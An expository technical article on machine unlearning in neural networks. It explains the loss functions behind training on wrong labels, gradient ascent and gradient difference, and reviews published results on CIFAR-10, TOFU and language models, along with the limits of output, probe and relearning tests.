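# Forgetting by optimisation in neural networks: gradient difference, uniform targets and logit dissimilarity

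## Forgetting in a neural network and how it is tested

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it forgets something, such as one person's records, a copyrighted book, a category of images or the steps for making a weapon. Interest grew with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which since 2018 has given people a right to have companies erase their personal data. Researchers often interpret this right as covering models trained on the data as well as the data itself, although Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that this is still debated.

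Information learned by a neural network has no address, so it can't be erased as simply as a row in a database. The network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic, and training gradually sets the weights, the numbers that govern this arithmetic, using all the training examples together. Training a new model without the unwanted material avoids this difficulty but takes the full computation of training. Methods that need less computation train the existing model a little further, so that its outputs on the unwanted material get worse. Four families of such methods are training on wrong labels, gradient difference, training towards a uniform output, and training away from the outputs of the original model. All four rely on a score computed from outputs, which doesn't determine what happens to the information inside the network.

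### From raw scores to a training signal

Suppose someone asks a language model for the founding year of the World Health Organization and offers four answers: 1948, which is correct, and then 1949, 1947 and 1946. (The question comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*; the four answers and the numbers below are only an illustration.) The network's last layer gives each answer a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_4$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

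$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the original model (the trained model before any attempt to make it forget) gives the four answers probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Logits of about 4.50, 1.79, 1.10 and 0 produce these probabilities, since their exponentials are about 90, 6, 3 and 1. Adding the same constant to all four logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between the logits matter. An image classifier converts logits to probabilities in the same way, with classes in place of answers. A language model writing free text does this over its whole vocabulary of tokens (words or pieces of words), once for every token it writes.

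Training needs a number for how wrong an output is, called a loss, and the usual choice is cross-entropy. For a target distribution $y$ it is

$$H(y,p) = -\sum_i y_i \ln p_i$$

When the target puts all its weight on one answer, the cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of that answer's probability. With 1948 as the label, the loss is −ln 0.90, or 0.105; with 1946, it would be 4.61. Entropy is the cross-entropy of a distribution with itself, $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, and measures how spread out the distribution is. The example has an entropy of 0.41 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The maximum for four answers is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, which occurs only when each has a probability of 0.25.

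The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i} = H(q,p) - H(q)$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it depends on their order. From the example's output to the even split it is 0.97, and in the other direction it is 1.37. If $q$ is a fixed target, its entropy is constant, so minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy, an identity that *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) states explicitly. The equivalence fails when the order is reversed, because the sum then includes the entropy of the model's own output.

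The gradient of a loss with respect to the logits gives, for each logit, how fast the loss rises as that logit rises. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, pushes each logit the opposite way. For softmax with cross-entropy the gradient is remarkably simple, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) derives it in a few lines:

$$\frac{\partial H(y,p)}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

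It is the model's probability minus the target's. Flipping the sign of the loss flips every entry, a move known as gradient ascent.

| Answer | Probability | Logit | Gradient, ordinary loss | Gradient, sign flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 (correct) | 0.90 | 4.50 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| 1949 | 0.06 | 1.79 | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| 1947 | 0.03 | 1.10 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| 1946 | 0.01 | 0 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

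Ordinary training on this question raises the logit for 1948 and lowers the other three. Reversing the sign of the loss lowers the logit for 1948 and raises the others, 1949 fastest because it was already the second most likely answer. *SIEVE* (2026), a forgetting method for models that handle both images and text, applies this reversed loss to every token of a forget example. Each column of gradients sums to zero because only differences between logits affect the probabilities. A method that lowers some logits must therefore raise others, and the gradient shows which ones. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) notes the same zero-sum property for the KL divergence in both directions.

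However, every method changes the logits indirectly, by changing the weights. A training step changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the logits, which also changes the logits for other questions that depend on the same weights.

### What to forget and what to keep

The forget set is the collection of examples whose influence, or whose subject matter, a developer wants out of the model. The retain set holds the examples on which behaviour should stay as it was. The retrained model is a model trained from scratch without the forget material, and it serves as the standard of comparison. Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, write the objective that most methods share as a sum of two parts:

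$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\big[\ell(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $D_f$ for the forget set and $D_r$ for the retain set, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over examples. The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model does badly on the forget set, and methods differ mainly in how they define this loss. The retain loss $\ell$ is typically ordinary cross-entropy. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. If $\lambda$ is zero, nothing in the objective protects the founding dates of other organisations while the model forgets this one. If $\lambda$ is very large, the model barely changes.

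In image classification, a researcher usually has all the training data and can split it cleanly into forget and retain sets. With large language models, outsiders seldom have the training corpus, and few could afford to retrain the model. Deeb and Roger used a general web corpus as the retain set when they made a language model forget the years of twentieth-century events. The forget set may not even have been in the original training data.

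### Two aims behind the same methods

A developer may want to undo the effect of training on particular examples, or to remove a whole capability or body of knowledge. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) call the first goal "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for the second.

Untraining has a settled definition. Training involves chance, so both retraining and the forgetting method yield a probability distribution over possible models. The method succeeds if, for every set $R$ of possible models,

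$$\Pr[\text{retrained}\in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{unlearned}\in R] + \delta$$

and the same holds with the two swapped. Small values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ make the two procedures nearly impossible to tell apart. The definition does not require the model to fail on the forget set. Take one ordinary cat photograph out of thousands and a retrained classifier will still recognise the cat, so the right amount of change is close to none. A cat that somebody mislabelled as a chair is another matter. The original model could only have memorised that label, and the retrained model would not reproduce it.

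For removing a capability, Triantafillou and colleagues propose a different reference, a model trained without any examples of the behaviour, whether or not they are in the forget set. The forget set is then only a sample of those examples, and forgetting has to generalise beyond it. They cite earlier experiments with corrupted training data, in which methods built for untraining failed catastrophically when the forget set contained only some of the corrupted examples.

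The two aims can require very different results for the founding date. If the forget set is a single encyclopaedia page, a model retrained without that page would still see 1948 in hundreds of other places in its training data and would give it a probability near 0.90. If the aim is to remove all knowledge of the date, the reference is a model whose training data never included it, which would presumably spread its probability over several plausible years. A forget loss that drives the probability of 1948 down to 0.001 matches neither reference model.

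Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for matching a retrained model. They argue that requests such as "forget harmful behaviour" depend on a policy choice, such as whether to block only step-by-step weapon instructions or a good deal of chemistry as well. By contrast, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Unlearning*, hold that for models with open-ended output, closeness to a retrained model is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that success should mean suppressing the target under many kinds of query. Bogen and colleagues give this view some support, noting that a model retrained without a certain phone number may still produce it by generalising from other phone numbers. But a model can pass a test of suppression alone while still containing all the target knowledge, so such a test is a poor guarantee when that knowledge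 is dangerous.

### Suppression and removal

Suppression keeps information out of a model's output, while removal takes it out of the model's weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input). Bogen and colleagues instead use "removal" to mean eliminating the influence of training data, typically by leaving the data out before training.

Deeb and Roger give removal from the weights an exact form. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, treated as something that could have turned out otherwise, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U$ the forgetting method. The method removes the information completely if and only if the mutual information is zero:

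$$I(U(\theta);Y) = 0$$

Under this definition, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 and the model had learned that date instead, the weights after forgetting would show no predictable difference. The definition suits only facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. It is also far stricter than anything an experimenter can check directly, because nobody can search billions of weights for every possible trace of a fact.

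A loss on outputs leaves room for either outcome. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, write an image classifier as

$$f(x) = W\phi(x) + b$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of features that the earlier layers compute from an image $x$, and $W$ and $b$ belong to the last layer, which turns features into logits. The logit for a forgotten class can fall because the features have lost what distinguished that class, or because $W$ now reads the same features differently. If the logits come out equal, the loss comes out equal. The objective permits removal, then, without rewarding it over suppression, and which of the two a given method produces is a question for experiment.

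### Three kinds of test

The easiest way to test forgetting is to measure the model's outputs. Researchers check accuracy on the forget set and the retain set, the probability of the forgotten answer, or the overlap between the model's text and a reference answer. However, a low score can have many causes. Yoon and colleagues observe that a blanket refusal can push text overlap towards zero, while a retrained model might well give a partly correct answer and score higher. It is more informative to compare the outputs with those of a model that never learned the material.

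A linear probe tests whether a network's activations still carry information about the forgotten class. The experimenter freezes the network, records its activations on labelled examples, and trains a linear classifier to predict the label from them. If the classifier can identify the forgotten class, the activations still carry that information in an easily readable form. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes such a result as a lower bound on what the activations hold, provided there is a baseline for comparison. The baseline is needed because a retrained model can also score well under a probe. A failed probe proves less, since the information may be in the activations in a form that no linear classifier can detect, or in the weights without appearing in those activations. Deeb and Roger mention models on which probes do poorly but jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's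 restrictions) still extract the knowledge.

Relearning tests check whether a lost ability is still stored in the weights. The experimenter trains the unlearned model further and measures how quickly, or how fully, the ability returns. A quick return suggests that the knowledge was never removed, but it is hard to define "quick". Deeb and Roger point out that the number of steps a model takes to regain its accuracy does not by itself show whether it recovered old knowledge or learned it again. Some unlearning methods also aim to slow further training, which would look like removal on this test.

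Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested all three methods on models whose internal state was known in advance. He invented 156 people and taught two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the birth cities of 108 of them, 48 of whom formed the forget set. One version of each model kept the facts, and another was never trained on the 48. A third learned them and then underwent a forgetting procedure with its lower layers frozen, so the facts stayed encoded in those layers by construction and only the output could change. He compared the frozen-layer models with the never-taught one using AUROC, where 0.5 means a test separates two groups no better than chance and 1.0 means it separates them perfectly.

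Accuracy on the forget questions, paraphrased or not, gave 0.51 to 0.58, so on behaviour alone the hidden facts looked absent. Probes on the last layer gave 0.81 to 0.89, and relearning gave 0.65 to 0.80. One output measure, the log-probability of the correct city, did expose the hiding. On GPT-2 it averaged −9 nats for the never-taught model, but −28 and −46 for the frozen-layer models. Lack of training on a person would not explain why a model ranks the true birthplace so far below the others. These are tiny models with one-word facts, and freezing layers is only one way to hide knowledge.

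Kaleem also tested models that had forgotten by negative preference optimisation, a restrained form of gradient ascent, with no layers frozen. They scored 0.52 to 0.62 on the probes, close to the never-taught model, but relearned the facts faster than it did. He suggests that the weights may stay close to their old values even after the activations lose any linear trace of the answer. The evidence that the two tests really disagree is limited, because the relearning scores ranged only from 0.58 to 0.69 and he compared them with a single never-taught model.

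## Training on wrong labels

Relabelling methods make a classifier fail on the forget examples by teaching it different answers. They replace the true label of each forget example with a substitute target, called a pseudo-label, and continue training as usual.

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, tested random relabelling as a baseline for their own method, which adds noise to the weights. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, replaced the labels of one class with random ones and trained on all the data again. The network then misclassified 88 per cent of that class's training images, compared with 100 per cent for a model retrained without the class. Labels drawn at random from all ten classes would be wrong about 90 per cent of the time, so the error rate is roughly what learning such labels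 would produce. When there were only 100 images to forget, the relabelled network still classified all of them correctly, while a model retrained without them misclassified 19 per cent.

Later researchers kept the name "random labels" but changed the recipe. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) describes a version that draws only from the retained classes and trains on the forget set alone. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, also exclude the true label but add a retain loss:

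$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f,\; y'\neq y}\big[H(y',p(x))\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\big[H(y,p(x))\big]$$

Here $y'$ is the random wrong label, $p(x)$ is the model's output and $H$ is cross-entropy. Both terms are ordinary training losses, and only the first uses a wrong label.

### Why avoiding the right answer reveals it

In the World Health Organization example, 1948, 1949, 1947 and 1946 start with probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. If each training step draws a label evenly from the three incorrect years, the average target is (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The first push on the logits is target minus probability, which on average is about (−0.90, +0.27, +0.30, +0.32). The push on 1948 is nine times as strong as under gradient ascent. The logit for 1946 rises fastest because its probability starts farthest below one third, whereas under gradient ascent the logit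 for 1949 rises fastest.

The gradient shrinks as the output nears the target. Training settles when each wrong year has a probability of about one third and 1948 has almost none, at an average loss of ln 3, or 1.10. The true answer is then the least likely of the four, so anyone who sees the probabilities and suspects the method can identify the founding date. A model that had never learned the date would not systematically rank 1948 last. Kaleem's frozen-layer models could be detected in much the same way, because they made the true birthplace far too improbable.

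When a model is trained to forget a whole image class, signs of the forgetting can appear in how it spreads probability over the other classes. A near-zero probability for the forgotten class is expected, because a model retrained without that class never predicts it either. Golatkar and colleagues compared the entropy of outputs on the forgotten images. The original model was confident about these images and the retrained model less so, but after training on random labels the entropies clustered tightly around the level of pure guessing. They call this a Streisand effect, after the singer whose attempt to suppress a photograph made it famous, and warn that such a procedure may reveal more about the forgotten images than the original model did.

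### Changing fewer weights

SalUn, short for saliency unlearning, keeps the random wrong label but restricts which weights may move. It computes the gradient of the ordinary loss on the forget set at the original weights $\theta_o$, then marks every weight whose gradient is at least as large as a threshold $\gamma$:

$$m = \mathbb{1}\big(|\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_o; D_f)| \ge \gamma\big), \qquad \theta_u = \theta_o + m\odot\Delta\theta$$

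The mask $m$ is 1 for marked weights and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Setting $\gamma$ to the median leaves half the weights unchanged.

Fan and colleagues tested this on a random tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, spread over all classes. The retrained model misclassified 5.2 per cent of these images, compared with 7.6 per cent after random labelling and 2.9 per cent after SalUn, so the two methods were about equally far from retraining. SalUn was much closer to retraining under a membership inference attack, which predicts from a model's outputs whether the model was trained on a given image. The attack classified 12.9 per cent of the images as unseen by the retrained model, 37.4 per cent after random labelling and 14.4 per cent after SalUn. SalUn took under three minutes, compared with 43 for retraining.

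The result depends heavily on which images the network is made to forget. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging Forgets*, searched for the tenth of CIFAR-10 whose influence was hardest to remove. A model retrained without those images classified every one correctly, and the attack classed none of them as unseen. After unlearning with random labels or SalUn, the networks still classified at least 98 per cent correctly, but the attack classed about 96 per cent as unseen. The outputs had therefore changed drastically, presumably in their confidence. Because the retrained model's "unseen" rate was zero, the high rate after relabelling is a sign of failure, and Fan and colleagues say that relabelling gives a false sense of effectiveness here.

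Methods without relabelling stayed much closer to the retrained model on these images. This is weak evidence in their favour, because a method that barely changes the network will closely match the retrained model whenever little change is needed. One of these methods retrains only the last few layers on the retain set. It also left almost no errors on a random forget set, where the retrained model got 5 per cent wrong.

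### The nearest wrong class

A model retrained without a class doesn't scatter that class's images at random. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Boundary Unlearning*, observed that most of them land in particular other classes, near the edges of those classes. Random labels also disturb the boundaries between retained classes for no good reason. Their method, boundary shrink, therefore looks for the wrong class nearest to each forget image:

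$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x H(y,p(x))\big)$$

This shifts every pixel value by a fixed amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss on the true label. The original model classifies the altered image $x'$, and its prediction becomes the pseudo-label for the unaltered image $x$. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way had 5.9 per cent accuracy on the forgotten class and 83.1 per cent test accuracy on the other classes, compared with 10.4 and 81.8 per cent with random labels. The retrained model had 0 and 85.7 per cent.

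Chen and colleagues also propose a faster variant, boundary expanding, which adds an eleventh output to the network, trains the network to assign the forget images to it, and then deletes that output. Accuracy on the forgotten class was 9.0 per cent afterwards.

*Targeted Unlearning Using Perturbed Sign Gradient Methods With Applications On Medical Images* (2025) extends boundary shrink so that a developer can steer forgotten images towards a chosen wrong class. It acknowledges that requiring misclassification departs from the usual definition of unlearning.

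*CovarNav* (Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues, 2023) drops the altered image and labels each example with the wrong class that has the largest logit in the original model's output. In the founding-date example, the label becomes 1949 and the target (0, 1, 0, 0), so the first push is about (−0.90, +0.94, −0.03, −0.01). The starting loss is −ln 0.06, or 2.81, compared with an average of 3.64 for random wrong labels. The model has to change less, which may explain why this target does less damage elsewhere.

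The true answer leaves a trace under this target too. If the logits could move freely in small steps, the logit for 1948 would fall faster than those for 1947 and 1946 while 1948 was more likely, but it would never drop below them, so 1948 would end up as the second most likely answer. Someone who knew the method could look for that answer instead of the least likely one. In a real network the logits depend on shared weights, so the order may change.

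### The CovarNav comparison

Abbasi and colleagues compared these targets on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of ten celebrities from VGGFace2. The task was to forget one class or one person without using the retain set. They also included a baseline meant to maximise the entropy of the output. The figures are test accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Training target | CIFAR-10, retained | CIFAR-10, forgotten | VGGFace2, retained | VGGFace2, forgotten |
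|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 86.5 | 0.0 | 76.7 | 0.0 |
| Random wrong label | 85.8 | 0.6 | 77.9 | 1.0 |
| Boundary shrink | 86.9 | 0.4 | 78.2 | 0.0 |
| Largest wrong logit | 89.0 | 0.0 | 77.9 | 0.0 |
| Maximum entropy | 81.7 | 16.1 | 78.0 | 8.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the largest wrong logit is clearly the best of the four targets. It also keeps 99.2 per cent accuracy on the retained training images, against 96.9 per cent for boundary shrink and 96.0 per cent for random labels. On the faces, all four targets preserve the retained classes about equally well, and three of them make the network forget almost completely.

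CovarNav adds a safeguard for the retained classes. It reconstructs stand-in images from the trained network and allows only weight changes $\Delta W$ for which $\Delta W x$ is approximately zero, where $x$ is the input that a layer receives from such an image. Using the class with the largest wrong logit as the label gave 89.0 per cent accuracy on the retained CIFAR-10 classes with or without this safeguard, so the choice of label accounts for nearly all of the result there. On VGGFace2, the safeguard raised retained accuracy from 77.9 to 81.0 per cent, but it also raised accuracy on the forgotten person from 0 to 3 per cent.

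Abbasi and colleagues also measured relearning, as the number of steps the unlearned model needed to come within 10 per cent of its old accuracy on the forget set, divided by the number a retrained model needed. A value of 1 would mean the two learn equally fast. On CIFAR-10, boundary shrink and the largest wrong logit both scored 6.4, and random labels scored 17. On the faces, random labels reached 152. Training on wrong labels had therefore made the networks much slower to learn the class than a network that had never seen it.

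By contrast, Golatkar and colleagues had found that networks trained on random labels relearned the forgotten images very quickly. The two groups used different networks and training procedures, and Golatkar and colleagues also trained on the retained data. In any case, slow relearning is poor evidence that information has been removed, since a network must undo the false labels before it can use any information it still holds about the images.

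### Imitating a retrained model

None of these targets is designed to reproduce the whole output of a retrained model. In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) test for differences from that output. A classifier trained without cars labels most of them as trucks. They therefore use images of the retained classes to train a small classifier that recognises trucks from the model's truck logit alone, then count how many car images it classifies as trucks. If the count for the unlearned model differs from the counts for three retrained models, this suggests that the unlearned model was once trained on cars.

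| Model | MNIST, 8 taken for 3 | CIFAR-10, car for truck | CIFAR-100, beaver for shrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 74.6 | 90.1 | 74.9 |
| Random labels | 46.1 | 35.2 | 11.1 |
| SalUn | 7.4 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Boundary unlearning | 9.2 | 21.5 | 13.7 |
| Tilted reweighting | 71.3 | 83.6 | 71.4 |

(MNIST consists of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes of photographs.) SalUn scores lowest on all three, even though it did well under the standard membership attack. Boundary unlearning's poor result is surprising, since its labels are supposed to come from the nearest class. This may be because Chen and colleagues use a fairly large $\epsilon$, which could carry an image past the class that a retrained model would choose. Further training on the retain set, without a forget loss, scored 76.7 on CIFAR-10, closer to the retrained model's score than any of the wrong-label methods.

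Tilted reweighting, their own method, builds its target in two steps. It first deletes the forgotten class $f$ from the original model's output and rescales the remainder:

$$\tilde p_i = \frac{p_i}{1-p_f}, \qquad \tilde p_f = 0$$

For the founding date this gives (0, 0.60, 0.30, 0.10). DELETE, a method that *Unlearning's Blind Spots* describes, arrives at the same distribution by setting the forgotten logit to minus infinity before the softmax. But retrained models favour similar classes more strongly than rescaling predicts. The second step therefore multiplies each probability by a factor that grows with the similarity $s_i$ between class $i$ and the forgotten one:

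$$q_i = \frac{\tilde p_i\,e^{\beta s_i}}{\sum_{j\neq f}\tilde p_j\,e^{\beta s_j}}$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ leaves $\tilde p$ unchanged, and larger values move more probability to the closest classes. Among all distributions with a given average similarity, this one is the closest to $\tilde p$ in KL divergence, so the tilt changes $\tilde p$ only as much as that average requires. Suppose the adjacent years 1949 and 1947 have similarity 1 to 1948, the year 1946 has similarity 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The target is then about (0, 0.64, 0.32, 0.04), and the first push is (−0.90, +0.58, +0.29, +0.03). The true year still ends up with the lowest probability, which suits a deleted image class, but for a fact the method would need to treat the true answer differently.

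The doctoral thesis *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) reports that tilted reweighting narrowed the gap to retrained models on CIFAR-10 by 46 per cent on the nearest-class test and 19 per cent on a stronger membership attack, relative to the best earlier method on each. The second figure is more convincing, because Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and his colleagues devised the nearest-class test alongside tilted reweighting.

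Jawandhia, Ahuja and colleagues (2026), in *PURGE*, use a target that takes less compute. They average the original model's outputs over the retain set and train the model towards that single distribution on every forget image. They argue that trained models rarely give uniform outputs, so an attack can easily detect a uniform target, whereas the average reflects the model's natural confusion.

On CIFAR-10 that reasoning looks doubtful. The original model classifies its training images almost perfectly and the nine retained classes are equally large, so its average output over the retained images must be close to one ninth for each retained class and zero for the forgotten one. Random wrong labels have the same average target, which gives a car equal probability of being labelled "frog" or "truck". This target differs from the uniform distribution by only about a tenth of a nat.

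PURGE does well on its own privacy test, in which an attack tries to tell the forgotten class's training images from its test images. The attack scored an AUROC of 0.496 against PURGE, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.469 for a uniform target and about 0.25 for gradient ascent. The test measures whether the model treats seen and unseen cars alike, so a model that gave every car the same strange output would pass, though the nearest-class test would probably detect the problem. Most of the results also come from a single random seed, so the difference between 0.496 and 0.469 is hard to interpret.

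Jawandhia and colleagues report a test accuracy of 84.5 per cent for PURGE and 93.5 per cent for SalUn, and they treat the difference as accuracy lost in exchange for privacy. Most of it seems to come from the scoring. They measure PURGE on all ten classes but copy the other methods' figures from the SalUn paper, which seems to leave out the forgotten class. The retrained model scores 92.5 per cent there, but a model that fails completely on one of ten equal classes can score at most 90 per cent. PURGE's accuracy on the forgotten class is 8.4 per cent, so its accuracy on the other nine is about 93 per cent.

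### Is imitation the better goal?

If the aim is untraining, the retrained model is the standard by definition, so imitating it is clearly better than making random errors. The worst-case images and the nearest-class test both show that models trained on wrong labels differ visibly from that standard, on typical photographs and on whole classes.

The case for matching a retrained model is less clear when a developer wants to remove a capability. Matching a model that never had the capability still avoids revealing the right answer by suppressing it, but the result may be unwelcome in use. A face recogniser that has forgotten one person would confidently give that person somebody else's name, whereas a flat output would at least signal doubt. The developer also has to guess what the retrained model would do. Tilted reweighting estimates this from class similarities, but checking the estimate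 directly would require the retrained model.

Neither goal determines what information remains inside the network. Suppose the network is trained to spread probability evenly for cars and to answer "truck" confidently for trucks. It can do both only if it can still tell cars from trucks, so training on random wrong labels favours keeping the distinction it is meant to remove. Tilted reweighting has the same problem whenever its target for a car differs from the usual output for a truck. Labelling every car "truck" would let the two classes merge in the network's features, though the loss wouldn't require it.

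## Gradient difference and its bounded variants

Training on wrong labels requires a wrong answer to train on. Gradient ascent, which flips the sign of the ordinary loss, needs only the right one. On the forget set, the objective to minimise is

$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\ln p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The idea is that training lowered the loss on these examples, so raising it should approximately reverse their effect.

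### A push that never fades

On the World Health Organization question, gradient ascent starts with a push of (−0.10, +0.06, +0.03, +0.01) on the four logits. The push on 1948 is always −(1 − p), where p is the probability of 1948. It is weak while the model is confident and grows as the model forgets. If the logits could move freely in small steps, the probabilities would pass through these values:

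| 1948 (correct) | 1949 | 1947 | 1946 | Push on the logit for 1948 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.03 | −0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.99 |

The logit for 1949 rises fastest throughout, so the model ends up giving that wrong answer with high confidence, whereas random wrong labels would have spread its probability across three years. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a similar outcome in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*: after gradient ascent with a retain term, and after related methods, full-sized language models fabricated answers instead of refusing.

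The last row also shows why the loss has no lower bound. At a probability of 0.01 the model almost never answers 1948, yet the push is ten times as strong as at the start, and at 0.0001 it is −0.9999. Since ln p has no lower limit, each further step reduces the log-probability by roughly the same amount, and the weights keep changing long after the model has stopped giving that answer.

Gradient ascent is also slow at the start. Klochkov (2025), in *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models*, points out that a model gives the tokens of a memorised passage probabilities close to 1, where the gradient is close to zero. Gradient ascent then speeds up as the model forgets and is fastest when nothing is left to forget, which makes it hard to stop at the right moment.

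### Adding a retain term

Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set:

$$L_{\text{GD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\ln p_\theta(y\mid x)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\ln p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, credit the method to Bo Liu, Qiang Liu and Peter Stone, who published *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* in 2022.

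Adding the retain term does not bound the total loss from below. The retain loss is never negative and usually starts near zero, so the total can still fall without limit as long as the forget term does. The retain term also acts late, because its gradient on the logit of a correct retained answer has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the answer's probability, and this is close to zero while the model still answers well. Once the gradient on a forgotten answer's logit has grown to 0.99, a retained answer must lose much of its probability before the retain term, at equal weight, produces a gradient as large.

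The retain term also does not constrain what the model writes in reply to a forget question. Most tokens in a forget example are ordinary words such as "was" and "founded", and gradient ascent makes them less likely in that context, along with the date. The objective does not specify what should replace them, so a fluent wrong sentence and a string of repeated tokens can score equally well.

### The fictitious authors of TOFU

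Gradient difference became a standard baseline through TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which Maini and colleagues introduced in 2024. They had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 invented authors, with 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. The original model is a language model fine-tuned on all 4,000 pairs, and the task is to forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors. Because no real text mentions these people, fine-tuning the same base model on the remaining authors gives a retrained model with little compute.

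TOFU measures forget quality as the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distributions of scores from the unlearned model and the retrained one. A value above 0.05 conventionally counts as meaningful forgetting, but it means only that the test did not detect a difference between the two models, which is weaker evidence than showing that they are alike. A separate model utility score covers the retained authors and real-world knowledge.

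Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tracked gradient ascent step by step on this task with Llama-2-7B-chat. When the model had to forget two of the 200 authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then dropped sharply, with or without a retain loss. On the larger forget sets, forget quality never reached 0.05. They call the drop "catastrophic collapse" and found no pattern in when to stop.

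Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025), in *SIMU*, show that a retain set can fail to protect knowledge it does not cover. They applied gradient difference to OLMo-1B, a small open language model. Exact-match accuracy on the retained authors fell from 78.8 to 63.0 per cent. On facts about the real world, which TOFU's retain set does not contain, it fell from 48.7 to 0.9 per cent, while the model still answered 26.5 per cent of the forget questions correctly. Switching the optimiser to Sophia, which takes the curvature of the loss into account, kept accuracy on world facts at 38.5 per cent. Their own method, which also limits which neurons may change, kept it at 42.7 per cent. The larger Llama-2-7B lost only seven points on world facts under plain gradient difference, but it hardly forgot anything, as its score on the forget set fell only from 85.3 to 72.8 per cent.

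A common test of general knowledge can miss this damage. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, used gradient difference to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget 100 real historical facts. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 59.6 to 57.5 per cent. But when another language model compared the original and unlearned models' free-text answers to everyday instructions, the unlearned model's win rate was 0.22, where 0.5 means equal quality. Many of its answers had degenerated into a single repeated token. A multiple-choice exam only requires the model to pick the most likely of a few options, so a model can pass it even if it can no longer write a sentence.

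Singh and colleagues note that many of TOFU's questions have yes-or-no answers, which a model can guess correctly half the time, and that the invented facts have no connections to anything else the model knows. The model also learns these facts in a brief fine-tuning run just before it is trained to forget them, so success on TOFU may not carry over to facts that appeared many times in pretraining. Lin and colleagues extend the benchmark to agents that keep a memory and search documents. Training such an agent's weights to forget a fact does not remove copies stored in its memory or documents.

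### When forgetting and retaining conflict

The Organization of American States was also founded in 1948. A weight change that lowers the logit for 1948 on the question about the World Health Organization may also lower it on a question about when the Organization of American States was founded. If the second question is in the retain set, its gradient opposes the change. Researchers measure this conflict by the cosine similarity between the forget gradient $g_f$ and the retain gradient $g_r$, taken over all the weights. A value of 1 means the two gradients point in the same direction, 0 means a step on one objective doesn't affect the other to a first approximation, and a negative value means a step that improves one worsens the other.

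Xiao and colleagues measured an average of −0.40 while gradient difference was removing knowledge of cyberattacks from Zephyr-7B. They argue that the two objectives should not have equal standing, because retention is the main task and forgetting should proceed only where it does no harm. One way to enforce this is PCGrad, a method from multi-task learning, which removes the part of the forget gradient that opposes the retain gradient whenever their dot product is negative:

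$$\tilde g_f = g_f - \frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

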